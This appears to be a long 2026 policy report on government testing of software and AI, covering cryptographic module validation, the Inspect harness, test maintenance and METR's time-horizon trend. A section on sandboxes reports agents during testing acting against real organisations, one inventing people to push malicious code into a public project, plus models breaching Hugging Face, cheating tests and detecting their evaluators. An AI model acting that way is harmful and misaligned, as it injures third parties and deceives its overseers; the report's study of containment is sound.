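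Validation was still slow for other reasons. In late November, more than 60 of the submitted modules were waiting for a laboratory to correct or explain something. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reported that one vendor, SafeLogic, had submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate before the end of the year. Six months after the submission, government reviewers were still checking the answers to their comments. Apple's laboratories began testing the cryptography in version 27 of its operating systems in October 2026, while government reviewers were still working on version 26.

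Apple's case is the most worrying one for AI because it shows that a programme can clear its backlog and still certify each product only at about the time its successor appears. Frontier models now follow each other within months, so a review that takes half a year would often finish after the developer had replaced the model.

### What happened on 21 September 2026

When the deadline for the old standard, FIPS 140-2, arrived, 202 modules were still going through the government's validation process. FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a "historical" list. Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that federal agencies should not include historical modules in new purchases. Agencies can keep using modules they already have if they accept the risk.

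In July, FedRAMP set out three choices for cloud companies. A company could switch to a module that already had a new certificate, keep using its old module, or switch early to a new module still in the queue for a certificate. If it chose either of the last two, it had to record the decision as an open vulnerability.

This had already happened on a larger scale in January 2017, when NIST began retiring certificates after five years. The historical list grew to 1,914 modules, which SafeLogic calculated was about two thirds of all modules the programme had ever validated.

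An expiry date pushes vendors to submit newer products for testing. But if the testers can't keep up, it also removes products from sale that have not become any less secure. Ada's changeover avoided this because vendors could get their compilers tested in time. Any AI testing body that sets expiry dates would first need to know whether it could keep up, which is hard to predict if companies decide how many new models there are.

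### What automation has changed

NIST's project to automate module validation brought together government staff, testing laboratories and vendors including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. In an earlier report on the project, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2025) still described the process as "heavily manual" and not keeping up with the industry.

The project's main product is a new submission system. A laboratory first describes the module, including its type and security level. The server then determines which requirements apply and lists the evidence needed, so reviewers no longer have to decide for each module whether, say, a rule about physical locks applies to software. The laboratory submits its evidence in a fixed format, and the server immediately flags gaps and contradictions that the laboratory would once have learned about from a reviewer months later. The server also assembles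 the public document describing the module's security from a standard template.

NIST was building these features into its live system during 2026. NIST's *Findings and Recommendations for Future Work* calls the server a "new front door" for submissions. The findings describe working tools but give no figure for the time saved.

The most likely explanation for the fall in the queue is that reviewers examined some modules less closely. That may have been a sensible use of 15 people, but it means that part of the programme's gain in speed came from reduced scrutiny. The project does not explain most of the fall, because the live system was still being developed while the queue was shrinking, and the focused reviews had begun earlier. Demand had not collapsed either, since the number of modules in laboratories fell only slightly.

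Automation involves a similar trade-off, because a faster system relies more on the honesty and competence of laboratories that the vendors pay. For some documentary requirements, the server passes an item if the submission points to the right entry in the vendor's security document. This confirms that the information is there, but the laboratory must check whether it is true. For other requirements, the government needs only the laboratory's assurance that it did the check.

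A mistake in the filter would also exempt every module of a given type from a check, whereas a reviewer who wrongly skips a requirement exempts only one module. But NIST could correct the filter once for everybody. A shared AI evaluation harness has the same risk and the same advantage, which is a good reason to publish its code.

### What the testing catches

The best evidence for the programme's rigour comes from its early years, when NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in about 48 per cent of the modules and 27 per cent of the algorithm implementations they tested. Vendors corrected these flaws before they received certificates. NIST concluded that, without the programme, a federal agency would have had only about an even chance of buying cryptography that worked correctly.

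Those percentages are high, even allowing for their weaknesses. NIST was reporting on its own programme, and the figures don't distinguish trivial flaws from ones that would have exposed every user's data. Some vendors may also have left mistakes for the laboratory to find because they knew testing was coming. The figures date from a time when many companies wrote their own cryptography, and a company that reuses a well-tested library today would probably make fewer errors. Still, half the products initially failed, so the testing had some effect, and there seem to be no later figures of the same kind.

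The case against the programme rests on products that passed.

### The USB drives

In the winter of 2009 to 2010, the German security company SySS showed that it could open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives had FIPS 140-2 certificates at the second of the four levels and used a strong encryption algorithm.

SySS unlocked the drives without breaking the encryption. When the owner typed a password, a program on the owner's computer checked it and then sent the drive a message to unlock. The message was the same whatever the password, so SySS wrote a small tool that made the program send it every time. Kingston recalled its affected drives, and the other two companies issued software updates.

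NIST first responded that the fault seemed to lie in the software that authorised decryption, which was outside the module it had certified. This was probably correct, but it did not help the drives' owners. The vendor chooses which part of a product to submit, and the certificate covers only that part, but buyers of a certified drive reasonably assume that somebody has checked whether a stranger can open it.

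AI evaluations have boundaries too. A government might test a model with its safeguards on, through one company's service, and report that the model refused to help with an attack. That result would be weak evidence of how the same model would behave in another company's product, with different safeguards and access to more tools.

### The Infineon keys

The fault known as ROCA was inside the boundary. In October 2017, a team led from Masaryk University revealed that a software library in chips from the German company Infineon generated weak keys. Certified products had used the library since at least 2012, including some with FIPS 140-2 certificates and some with high-level certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products.

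The keys were for RSA, an algorithm whose security depends on two large secret prime numbers. The owner publishes the product of the two primes, and anyone who can work out the primes can impersonate the owner or read private messages. The primes therefore have to be hard to guess. Infineon's library constructed each prime, p, from this formula:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first several prime numbers, k and a are random whole numbers, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. The formula saves time because it never produces a number divisible by one of those small primes, so the chip has fewer non-prime candidates to reject.

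It also makes the primes much easier to guess. Suppose M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, or 210. A prime larger than 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. The loss was far greater at the sizes Infineon used, where a 256-bit prime had only about 99 bits of unpredictability.

The published product of two such primes shows the same pattern, so an attacker could recognise a weak key almost instantly and then use a known mathematical method to find the primes. The team estimated that finding them would take at most about 97 days on one processor for a 1,024-bit key and about 140 years for a 2,048-bit key. An attacker can divide the work among thousands of rented processors, so a criminal group or a government could break even the longer key. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

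The keys could get through testing because their numbers were prime and had the right length, and the chip encrypted and decrypted correctly with them. People found the pattern by comparing large numbers of keys. Members of the same research group had earlier collected tens of millions of keys to learn whether a key revealed which product had made it. AI evaluators who mark answers one at a time could miss a comparable fault, such as a model giving slightly worse help to one group of users.

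A conformance test also doesn't detect faults in the standard itself. Products passed by correctly implementing Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST later withdrew after reports that it contained a backdoor.

Neither case shows that validation was useless. The programme's early figures count flaws that testers found, while ROCA and the USB drives are famous because testers missed their flaws, and nobody has a complete list of what testers caught or missed. The sec-certs researchers have tried to improve on this evidence by matching Common Criteria products with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They found that some certification requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is only a correlation, since a careful company may both choose stricter requirements and write better code. Testing programmes ought to do this sort of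 study on themselves, but in this case outsiders had to build the tools.

### Certificates and security patches

A certificate applies to an exact version of a module. *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from the security vendor Keyfactor, tells companies to expect auditors to check whether the version they are running matches the one on the certificate.

A vendor may fix a serious flaw in a certified module within a week, but the certificate doesn't cover the fixed version. An agency must then either install the fix and break the purchasing rules, or keep the certified version with its flaw. NIST's official view is that unvalidated cryptography gives no protection at all, which taken literally means that data encrypted with the fixed version counts as unencrypted.

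A longer queue makes this choice worse. It also affects how companies design products. Lawlor advises vendors to submit the smallest usable module and reuse it as widely as possible. This makes sense because the vendor can patch the rest of the product without touching the certified part. But the certificate for a smaller module covers less of the product, and the USB drives failed in the part that the certificate did not cover.

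NIST has made patching easier by creating a separate kind of submission for changes that fix a publicly listed vulnerability, so vendors don't have to repeat the whole validation. Under the 2024 arrangements, modules with interim certificates could also use this route. But by October 2025, according to Lawlor, vendors could no longer submit changes to modules under the old standard, although those certificates had almost a year left to run. The automation project also started with complete submissions for new modules and left vulnerability fixes for a later phase, even though delaying a fix does more harm than delaying any other submission.

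AI developers change their products more often than most makers of cryptographic modules do. After release, they adjust safeguards, system instructions and sometimes the model itself, often to correct a problem that users have found. A government certificate tied to one exact version would either lapse constantly or give the developer a reason to postpone improvements. The government could instead certify a version and require the developer to rerun automated tests after each change, with a full review only if the results changed by more than a stated amount. This would work best for the parts of an evaluation that software can score, and the public body would still have to decide which changes were too large to rely on the automated tests alone.

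FedRAMP now treats a missing certificate as one risk among several. A cloud company may run a new module before its validation is complete, as long as it records and manages the risk. This is more realistic than regarding the data as unencrypted, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the company the certificate was supposed to help. FedRAMP tells companies that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here".

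## What AI evaluation software have governments built, and what does it take to maintain?

Most of the AI evaluation software that governments have written so far helps people run tests but doesn't certify the results, unlike compiler testing and cryptographic validation, which both ended in a certificate. The leading example is Inspect, the evaluation harness from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a directorate of the UK's science department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

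### How Inspect runs a test

A complete evaluation in Inspect is called a "task" and has three main components, according to AISI's documentation, *Inspect*. The dataset is a table with a row for each question, giving the prompt and either the right answer or advice on marking. The solver handles everything between the prompt and the final answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, while others tell the model to reason first, ask it to criticise its own answer, or let it use tools over many steps. The scorer then marks the final answer using the right answer or marking advice in the dataset.

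In one example from the documentation, the prompts are short stories about people moving objects around a house, and the model has to predict where someone will look for a sweater. A second model grades the answer because it may be a long paragraph.

The test of forty imitation office networks needs more machinery, but the code is still short. Leaving out the lines that import each component, it might look like this:

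```python
@task
def payroll():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("networks.jsonl"),
        solver=react(tools=[bash(timeout=60)]),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=100,
        epochs=5,
    )
```

The dataset file has forty rows. Row 7, for example, contains a prompt with an employee's login and an instruction to find the payroll file, and a target, which is the random code inside that file. Inspect starts network 7 in Docker, a program that runs small isolated computing environments called containers, and sends the model the prompt. Inspect runs the model's commands inside the container, stops any command that runs for more than a minute, and ends the attempt at a hundred messages if the model has not submitted an answer. The scorer checks whether the answer includes the code.

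The last setting makes Inspect run the model on each network five times, for 200 attempts in all. If the model finds the code on network 7 in three of the five attempts, that network contributes 0.6 to the average.

Inspect saves the prompts, commands, outputs and scores in a log that people can read. Evaluators can test another company's model by changing one setting in the command that starts the run. A person can also attempt the same task in the same sandbox, which gives a human score for comparison.

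An experienced user can write these lines in a few minutes, but building forty realistic networks and working out whether a hundred messages is a fair limit both take far longer.

### Who uses it and who writes it

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, replaced its own harness with Inspect after a three-month trial, even though it had already run tens of thousands of samples through the old one. One reason it gave, in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, was that evaluators were all solving the same engineering problems separately. METR, an American nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has built its own cloud testing platform on top of Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes use Inspect. They think it could become the standard tool for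 public bodies, companies and nonprofits, but only with sustained government support.

The project is more fragile than its number of contributors makes it look. That number grew from just over 50 in November 2024, when AISI launched a companion collection of tests, to more than 240 by June 2026. But of the contributions made by fifteen of the most active accounts, as listed by ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, about half came from two accounts belonging to JJ Allaire. Adding a third account brings the share to about three quarters.

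Allaire, who founded RStudio, the company behind a popular program for statisticians, built Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI (Husain, 2025, *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*). By June 2026 he had founded another organisation, Meridian Labs. Governments often struggle to hire people like this, so a sabbatical was a clever way to get a good harness quickly. But it also meant AISI would have to maintain the project after its main author left.

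Outsiders do some of that work. A programmer supported by charitable donations planned to spend two months on Inspect and stayed for seven, according to Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*. The maintainers of Inspect and its sister projects accepted 56 of the programmer's code changes, including support for new kinds of agent.

Inspect is still active. The November 2026 release of its companion collection requires version 0.3.285 or later of the harness. If AISI stopped work on Inspect, METR or Apollo could legally copy the code and continue developing it, so a harness is safer for other organisations to depend on than a government testing service.

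### The other four layers

A testing body needs more than a harness. On 18 June 2026, AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the methods and infrastructure it had developed over two years, along with the code it could publish. The Playbook divides the work into five layers, and Inspect belongs to the top one.

| Layer | What it provides | In the office network test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | The framework for writing, running and scoring tests | Inspect and the forty tasks |
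| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the test | Keeps the model's commands away from real networks |
| Connect | A checkpoint between researchers and the companies serving models | Records each call to the model and limits spending |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power | Gives the evaluator somewhere to build and start the test |
| Scale | Supercomputer capacity for hosting very large models | Needed if the model is one that anyone can download |

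AISI says that most teams attempting serious evaluations build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. A government that adopted Inspect would therefore save perhaps a year of programming, but it would still need engineers for the other four layers. AISI showed the Playbook to other governments at a July meeting in Seoul, which it describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

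### Inspect Evals

Inspect's companion collection, Inspect Evals, is the best-documented example of the work that upkeep requires. It contains published tests, mostly by academics and companies, that volunteers and contractors have rewritten to run in Inspect. AISI created it with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit. AISI, METR and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, have all used it. CAISI based its version of the hacking test Cybench on the collection's copy.

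Rewriting a published test is difficult because researchers often leave out the settings they used, and their code may have bugs. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia did it. Volunteer engineers worked in groups of five to ten under one project manager, and each group had five weeks. They planned each conversion, wrote it and checked one another's work. They then ran leading models on part of the test and compared the scores with the published ones. They had to investigate differences of more than 5 per cent, which were fairly common.

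To save money, contributors often limited these checks to $100 of model use or 10 to 20 per cent of the questions. This risks missing faults that affect only a few questions. Somebody also had to repeat the manual checks whenever the test's code changed.

Language models vary in their answers, so the maintainers needed a rule for how many times to ask each question. They used this one:

E[σ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

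Here σ² is how much a model's score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, and E[σ²] is its average over all questions. K is the number of attempts per question, and Var(x̄) is how much the average score differs between questions. Suppose E[σ²] is 0.12 and Var(x̄) is 0.10. With one attempt per question, the random variation is larger than the real differences between questions. Ten attempts reduce the random variation to 0.012, and further attempts add little. To estimate E[σ²] and Var(x̄), the maintainers put 100 questions to a model ten times each, which requires 1,000 answers before the main test begins. That is practical for short questions, but much less so for an agent that works for hours on each task.

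### The funding gap of autumn 2025

AISI had been paying Arcadia Impact to manage the collection since January 2025. In autumn 2025, when the collection had more than 90 tests, Arcadia asked AISI to fund an increase in capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0. AISI's budget was tight, and a new requirement to pay value added tax out of the contract reduced the money further, so Arcadia ended up with enough for only 1.2 full-time staff.

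The maintainers had promised to answer proposed code changes and bug reports within three days. They calculated from past records that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to do so 80 per cent of the time, but they expected to have fewer than 45. The figures are probably weekly, since 1.2 full-time staff work about 45 hours a week. Their estimate left out urgent requests, which sometimes needed an answer within a day, and any growth in demand.

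Arcadia appealed for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. AISI's contract was worth £53,000 for September to November, and the appeal would bring the total to about £90,000, enough for roughly three staff. Donors gave the full amount. One was Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which depends on Inspect. He and another donor, Neel Nanda, thought a larger funder should take over.

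People appealing for money naturally stress what will go wrong without it. Several contributors quoted in the same appeal also praised Arcadia for prompt reviews, which one said usually came within a day. But Arcadia collected specific complaints from six staff at AISI and two at the American centre. Some tests crashed. Others kept running but gave wrong results because a tool was badly configured or the model had found a way to cheat. Changing how a test was marked often meant editing its source code. Some tests stopped working altogether when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, released version 4.0.0 of a library that many tests relied on.

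Faults that produce no error message matter most. If a tool in the payroll test fails this way, the log records an ordinary failure, and a government could wrongly report that the model can't do the task. The maintainers tried to prevent this by reading logs to confirm that a model or a person could complete the tasks. Some government staff trusted the collection so little that they repeated these checks themselves, which lost much of the benefit of sharing it.

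Compiler test suites also had faults, but somebody could correct a COBOL test and expect it to work for years. The tests in Inspect Evals need regular repair even when nobody wants to alter them, because they depend on dozens of outside software packages that change without warning.

### Closing the collection to new code

By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 tests. The maintainers gave up trying to keep them all in one package, and on 8 May they stopped accepting code for new tests. Authors now keep a new test in their own online repository and submit a short file with its location, and Inspect Evals lists the test in a public register. Existing tests stayed in the collection.

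Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons for moving away from a central collection of tests. A test has to stay the same for its results to be comparable over time, but fixing the package versions each test uses creates conflicts when the tests share one installation. Users also wanted reliable tests, but the checks this required were so laborious that they discouraged people from submitting tests. Helm, a project that packages software for cloud computers, had similar problems with its own central collection and made the same change.

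Because each test is installed separately, an update to one can no longer break another. But to join the register, a test now has to meet only four simple technical requirements, such as using Inspect and specifying fixed versions of any outside material. The maintainers run some automatic quality checks and plan to show users the results, but most of these checks don't affect whether a test is listed. Anyone who wants to rely on a listed test has to assess its quality and find out whether its author still repairs it.

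This was a reasonable choice for a team of that size, and it probably suits researchers, who can try several tests and discard the bad ones. It suits a government less well, because an official deciding whether a new model is dangerous needs a few tests in excellent condition more than a long list. AISI could have paid for a small core of fully maintained tests alongside the register. The older tests, which nobody chose for this purpose, may come to serve as that core.

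Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, was maintaining the package by the time *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) was released on 23 November. It accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload logs showing the problem, which the maintainers then examine. The package still works, although one science test won't run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because it needs another package that installs only with older versions.

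The collection still exists, but in two years its maintainers have gone from inviting anyone to add a test to restricting who can repair one. The main constraint throughout was how much time competent code reviewers had.

### Keeping agents contained

Inspect can run a model's commands in a sandbox, but someone has to decide what the sandbox should allow. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that these decisions also need upkeep.

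OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face on their own during OpenAI's safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the breach as one of two developments that had underlined the growing risks.

The other happened at AISI, where security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its evaluators had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it, but the project's maintainer refused the code. AISI shut down the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

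AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would; they did not escape from their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was using purpose-built software to monitor the runs live. In some runs, AISI had also set up the instructions wrongly, which led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. Such a mistake would normally only make a score unreliable, but here it may have made agents more likely to break the rules.

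AISI was probably better prepared for this than most public bodies would be, because its staff knew a great deal about containment. According to its blog, in March 2026 it published a test of whether agents could break out of containers, and in April it described an agent that worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was testing it. Even with this expertise, a routine setting had become unsafe.

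AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that several AISI teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how they designed tests. AISI could then resume most of its evaluations, about nine weeks after the alert. That is a long interruption when developers release new models every few months. Tighter controls may also make some tests less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet.

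In November, Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that recommends using passwords and permissions that expire quickly, rehearsing emergency shutdowns, and not relying on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards to contain it. The guidance counts monitoring and containment as part of the test harness. By that definition, a harness is a security system, so a government that publishes one should expect to keep updating it for as long as people use it to test dangerous models.

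### What the United States has built

NIST has produced more written guidance than AISI, but less software for testing frontier models. On 26 July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, a free program mainly for measuring how well a model withstands attacks, such as tampering with its training data. Dioptra is useful for comparing defences under controlled conditions, but it was not designed for testing agents in a simulated office. Frontier evaluators have never used it nearly as widely as Inspect.

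NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework is a method for designing tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes four stages in which an organisation works out what it wants to know about an AI system and assembles a set of "events" to measure it, like those in a decathlon. A hospital and a bank could use the same method and produce quite different tests. NIST published the first draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. A document like this takes little work to maintain, but it helps only organisations that have the staff to build the events.

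In its outline for a proposed international standard on AI testing, NIST says it will write a first draft for a standards committee but does not expect to maintain the text after that. NIST handed over its compiler tests in a similar way, but this time it announced the handover before starting.

CAISSI has looked to a company, Scale AI, for test suites. They signed a research agreement in February 2025, and the first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, appeared 20 months later. The government chose the subject. FedScoop reported that DualChem has 600 questions, which experts selected and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked. The questions cover chemistry that could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein.

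Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent, so the test can still distinguish between models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. With 600 questions, a score of 50 per cent has a sampling error margin of about 4 percentage points either way, far narrower than with a suite of ten or forty tasks.

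Scale has kept the questions private. Its head of policy said that it could "easily" build a similar test in any other field the government cares about. Scale has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells testing services, and 20 months for one test in one field is not obviously quick. The arrangement spares CAISSI from employing the chemists. But DualChem will need new questions once the models improve, and CAISSI will then have to get Scale to write them or find the money to pay someone else.

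### Singapore, Japan, China and the European Union

Singapore released Project Moonshot in May 2024, the same month as Inspect. The AI Verify Foundation, set up by the country's digital regulator, develops it as free software. Moonshot combines ready-made tests with tools for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into misbehaving. It is largely for companies checking their own chatbots and applications. A company with a customer service chatbot mainly needs to know whether the chatbot leaks personal data or gives offensive answers, and tests for those problems become too easy more slowly than tests of expert hacking.

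Singapore has also worked on testing methods with other governments. In a joint exercise on AI agents published in July 2025, its safety institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, while AISI led the work on hacking. The participants were more interested in problems with testing agents than in the models' scores. Such exercises let a small country improve tests in the languages it cares about without building everything else.

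Japan's AI Safety Institute released a free evaluation tool in 2025 to accompany its written guide on what AI safety tests should cover. In China, state-backed laboratories have built much of the evaluation software. In 2023, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched FlagEval and the Shanghai AI Laboratory launched OpenCompass, both large testing platforms. OpenCompass includes a harness and a big collection of tests, roughly like Inspect and Inspect Evals combined. These laboratories also develop models, so their engineers have a daily reason to keep the software working, but the laboratories are less independent as testers.

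The European Commission has mostly chosen to buy evaluation software rather than build it. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work to help its AI Office test models for serious risks, including software to run tests on agents. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, with the Swiss company LatticeFlow, released COMPL-AI, a free set of tests based on the EU's AI Act, which the Commission welcomed but does not own.

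The launch date of a government tool is much easier to find than the number of people still working on it. Inspect stands out because its users are testing organisations, which notice faults and have engineers who can fix them. Without demanding users, even a tool with a more prominent launch could deteriorate for a long time before anyone complained.

### Budgets

CAISI has about $10 million a year, while AISI has had roughly £66 million a year, or eight to nine times as much at recent exchange rates. The difference in spending on tests is smaller than this, because AISI also pays for research and grants, CAISI can draw on the rest of NIST, and other American agencies have their own testing programmes. The gap still helps explain why Britain wrote its own harness, while the United States reused parts of an existing one.

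AISI's director, Beaumont, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. The review also lists separate tools for sandboxing, for hacking tests and for experiments on controlling AI agents. AISI pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider it successful at recruiting technical staff. They warn against spreading those staff over too many tasks.

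Maintaining the software is a small part of such a budget. Arcadia's full plan for autumn 2025 came to about £30,000 per full-time person for three months, or £120,000 a year. At that rate, ten engineers working only on a harness and its tests would cost £1.2 million a year, less than 2 per cent of AISI's budget but about 16 per cent of CAISSI's. A country with a smaller testing budget than CAISSI's would do better to contribute an engineer or two to Inspect than to build a competing framework.

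Running the tests can cost far more than maintaining them. In July 2026 AISI reported that agents can do more when evaluators give them more computing power, so a low-budget test may make a model look safer than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". These costs rise with each generation of models and compete with repairs for funding.

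Repairs are easy to postpone because the effects of delay show up slowly. Arcadia turned to charitable donors to cover a shortfall of about £37,000. AISI spends £66 million a year, or roughly that amount every five hours. It could have afforded to cover the shortfall, so the trouble at Inspect Evals came more from AISI's priorities than from the size of its budget.

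## How fast do AI tests go out of date, and can a public body replace them in time?

Even if a government maintains every test perfectly, the newest models may pass them all. The best-known measurement of how quickly this happens comes from METR, the nonprofit that built its testing platform on Inspect.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

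p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent should complete about 73 per cent of two-hour tasks and 27 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

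A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. The agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

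METR needed the new set because its old one could no longer measure the strongest models reliably. METR's January 2026 update had expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its February 2026 progress report already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate for one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It couldn't reliably rank models above that level for about six months, until the harder suite came out in November.

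### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a private nonprofit, launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts an agent into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal, so the agent has to explore, remember and plan (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). People could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that low scores were partly due to the harness, the software that runs the model through the test. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other condensed older material. On one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with both settings on.

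Later scores came in pairs, one from ARC Prize's standard harness and one from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | No figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the September run on the standard harness cost $26,000. Constantin (2026) attributes the higher score to OpenAI's harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This is a fair complaint when comparing companies under equal conditions, but a government that wants to know what a model could do for an attacker needs the higher score, because an attacker could use the same settings.

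By that score, ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. If a public body had spent those six months approving the test, it would have started using it in the month a model reached 99.9 per cent. Private ownership evidently doesn't stop a test from ageing. The foundation had no procurement rules to follow, and its previous test, ARC-AGI-2, fared little better. Faisal reports that the winning competition score on that test rose from about 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026.

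### What a slow review costs

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it doubles five times during an 18-month review and becomes 32 (2⁵) times as long. The table repeats this calculation for shorter reviews and slower trends. The middle column uses an estimate from AISI's *More compute, more capability* for hacking tasks from late 2024 onwards.

| Length of review | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3.6 months |
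|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5.9-fold | 14-fold | 32-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 month | 1.10-fold | 1.16-fold | 1.21-fold |

Suppose the best model has a horizon of five hours when the review starts, and the longest tasks in the suite take a person 20 hours. At the fastest rate, the horizon reaches about six hours after one month and 16 hours after six months, when the suite can still just about separate the leading models. If the review takes 18 months, the horizon reaches 160 hours, or four working weeks, and the suite is obsolete by the time it is approved. A government review could plausibly take that long, since encryption products have sometimes waited up to two years for their certificates.

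By the same arithmetic, a suite must start with tasks about ten times as long as the current horizon to last a year. With a horizon of 27 hours, each task would take about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would take 27,000 hours of specialist work. At $100 an hour, this would cost $2.7 million, more than a quarter of CAISSI's annual budget. Even if everybody started on the same day, the horizon would grow by more than a third before they finished. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates. The time and money needed to measure them are a likely reason.

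### Where the arithmetic misleads

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change would put the 18-month figure between 23-fold and 47-fold. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis does not show whether the trend will continue for another 18 months.

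A 32-fold longer horizon also doesn't mean a model is 32 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less for today's leading models, whose horizons are well past thirty minutes.

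Applying a software trend to other subjects is the bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have focused their training. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that even research work inside AI companies looks quite different from the software trend. By Naam's calculation, horizons extrapolated from METR's data at an 80 per cent success rate are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's.

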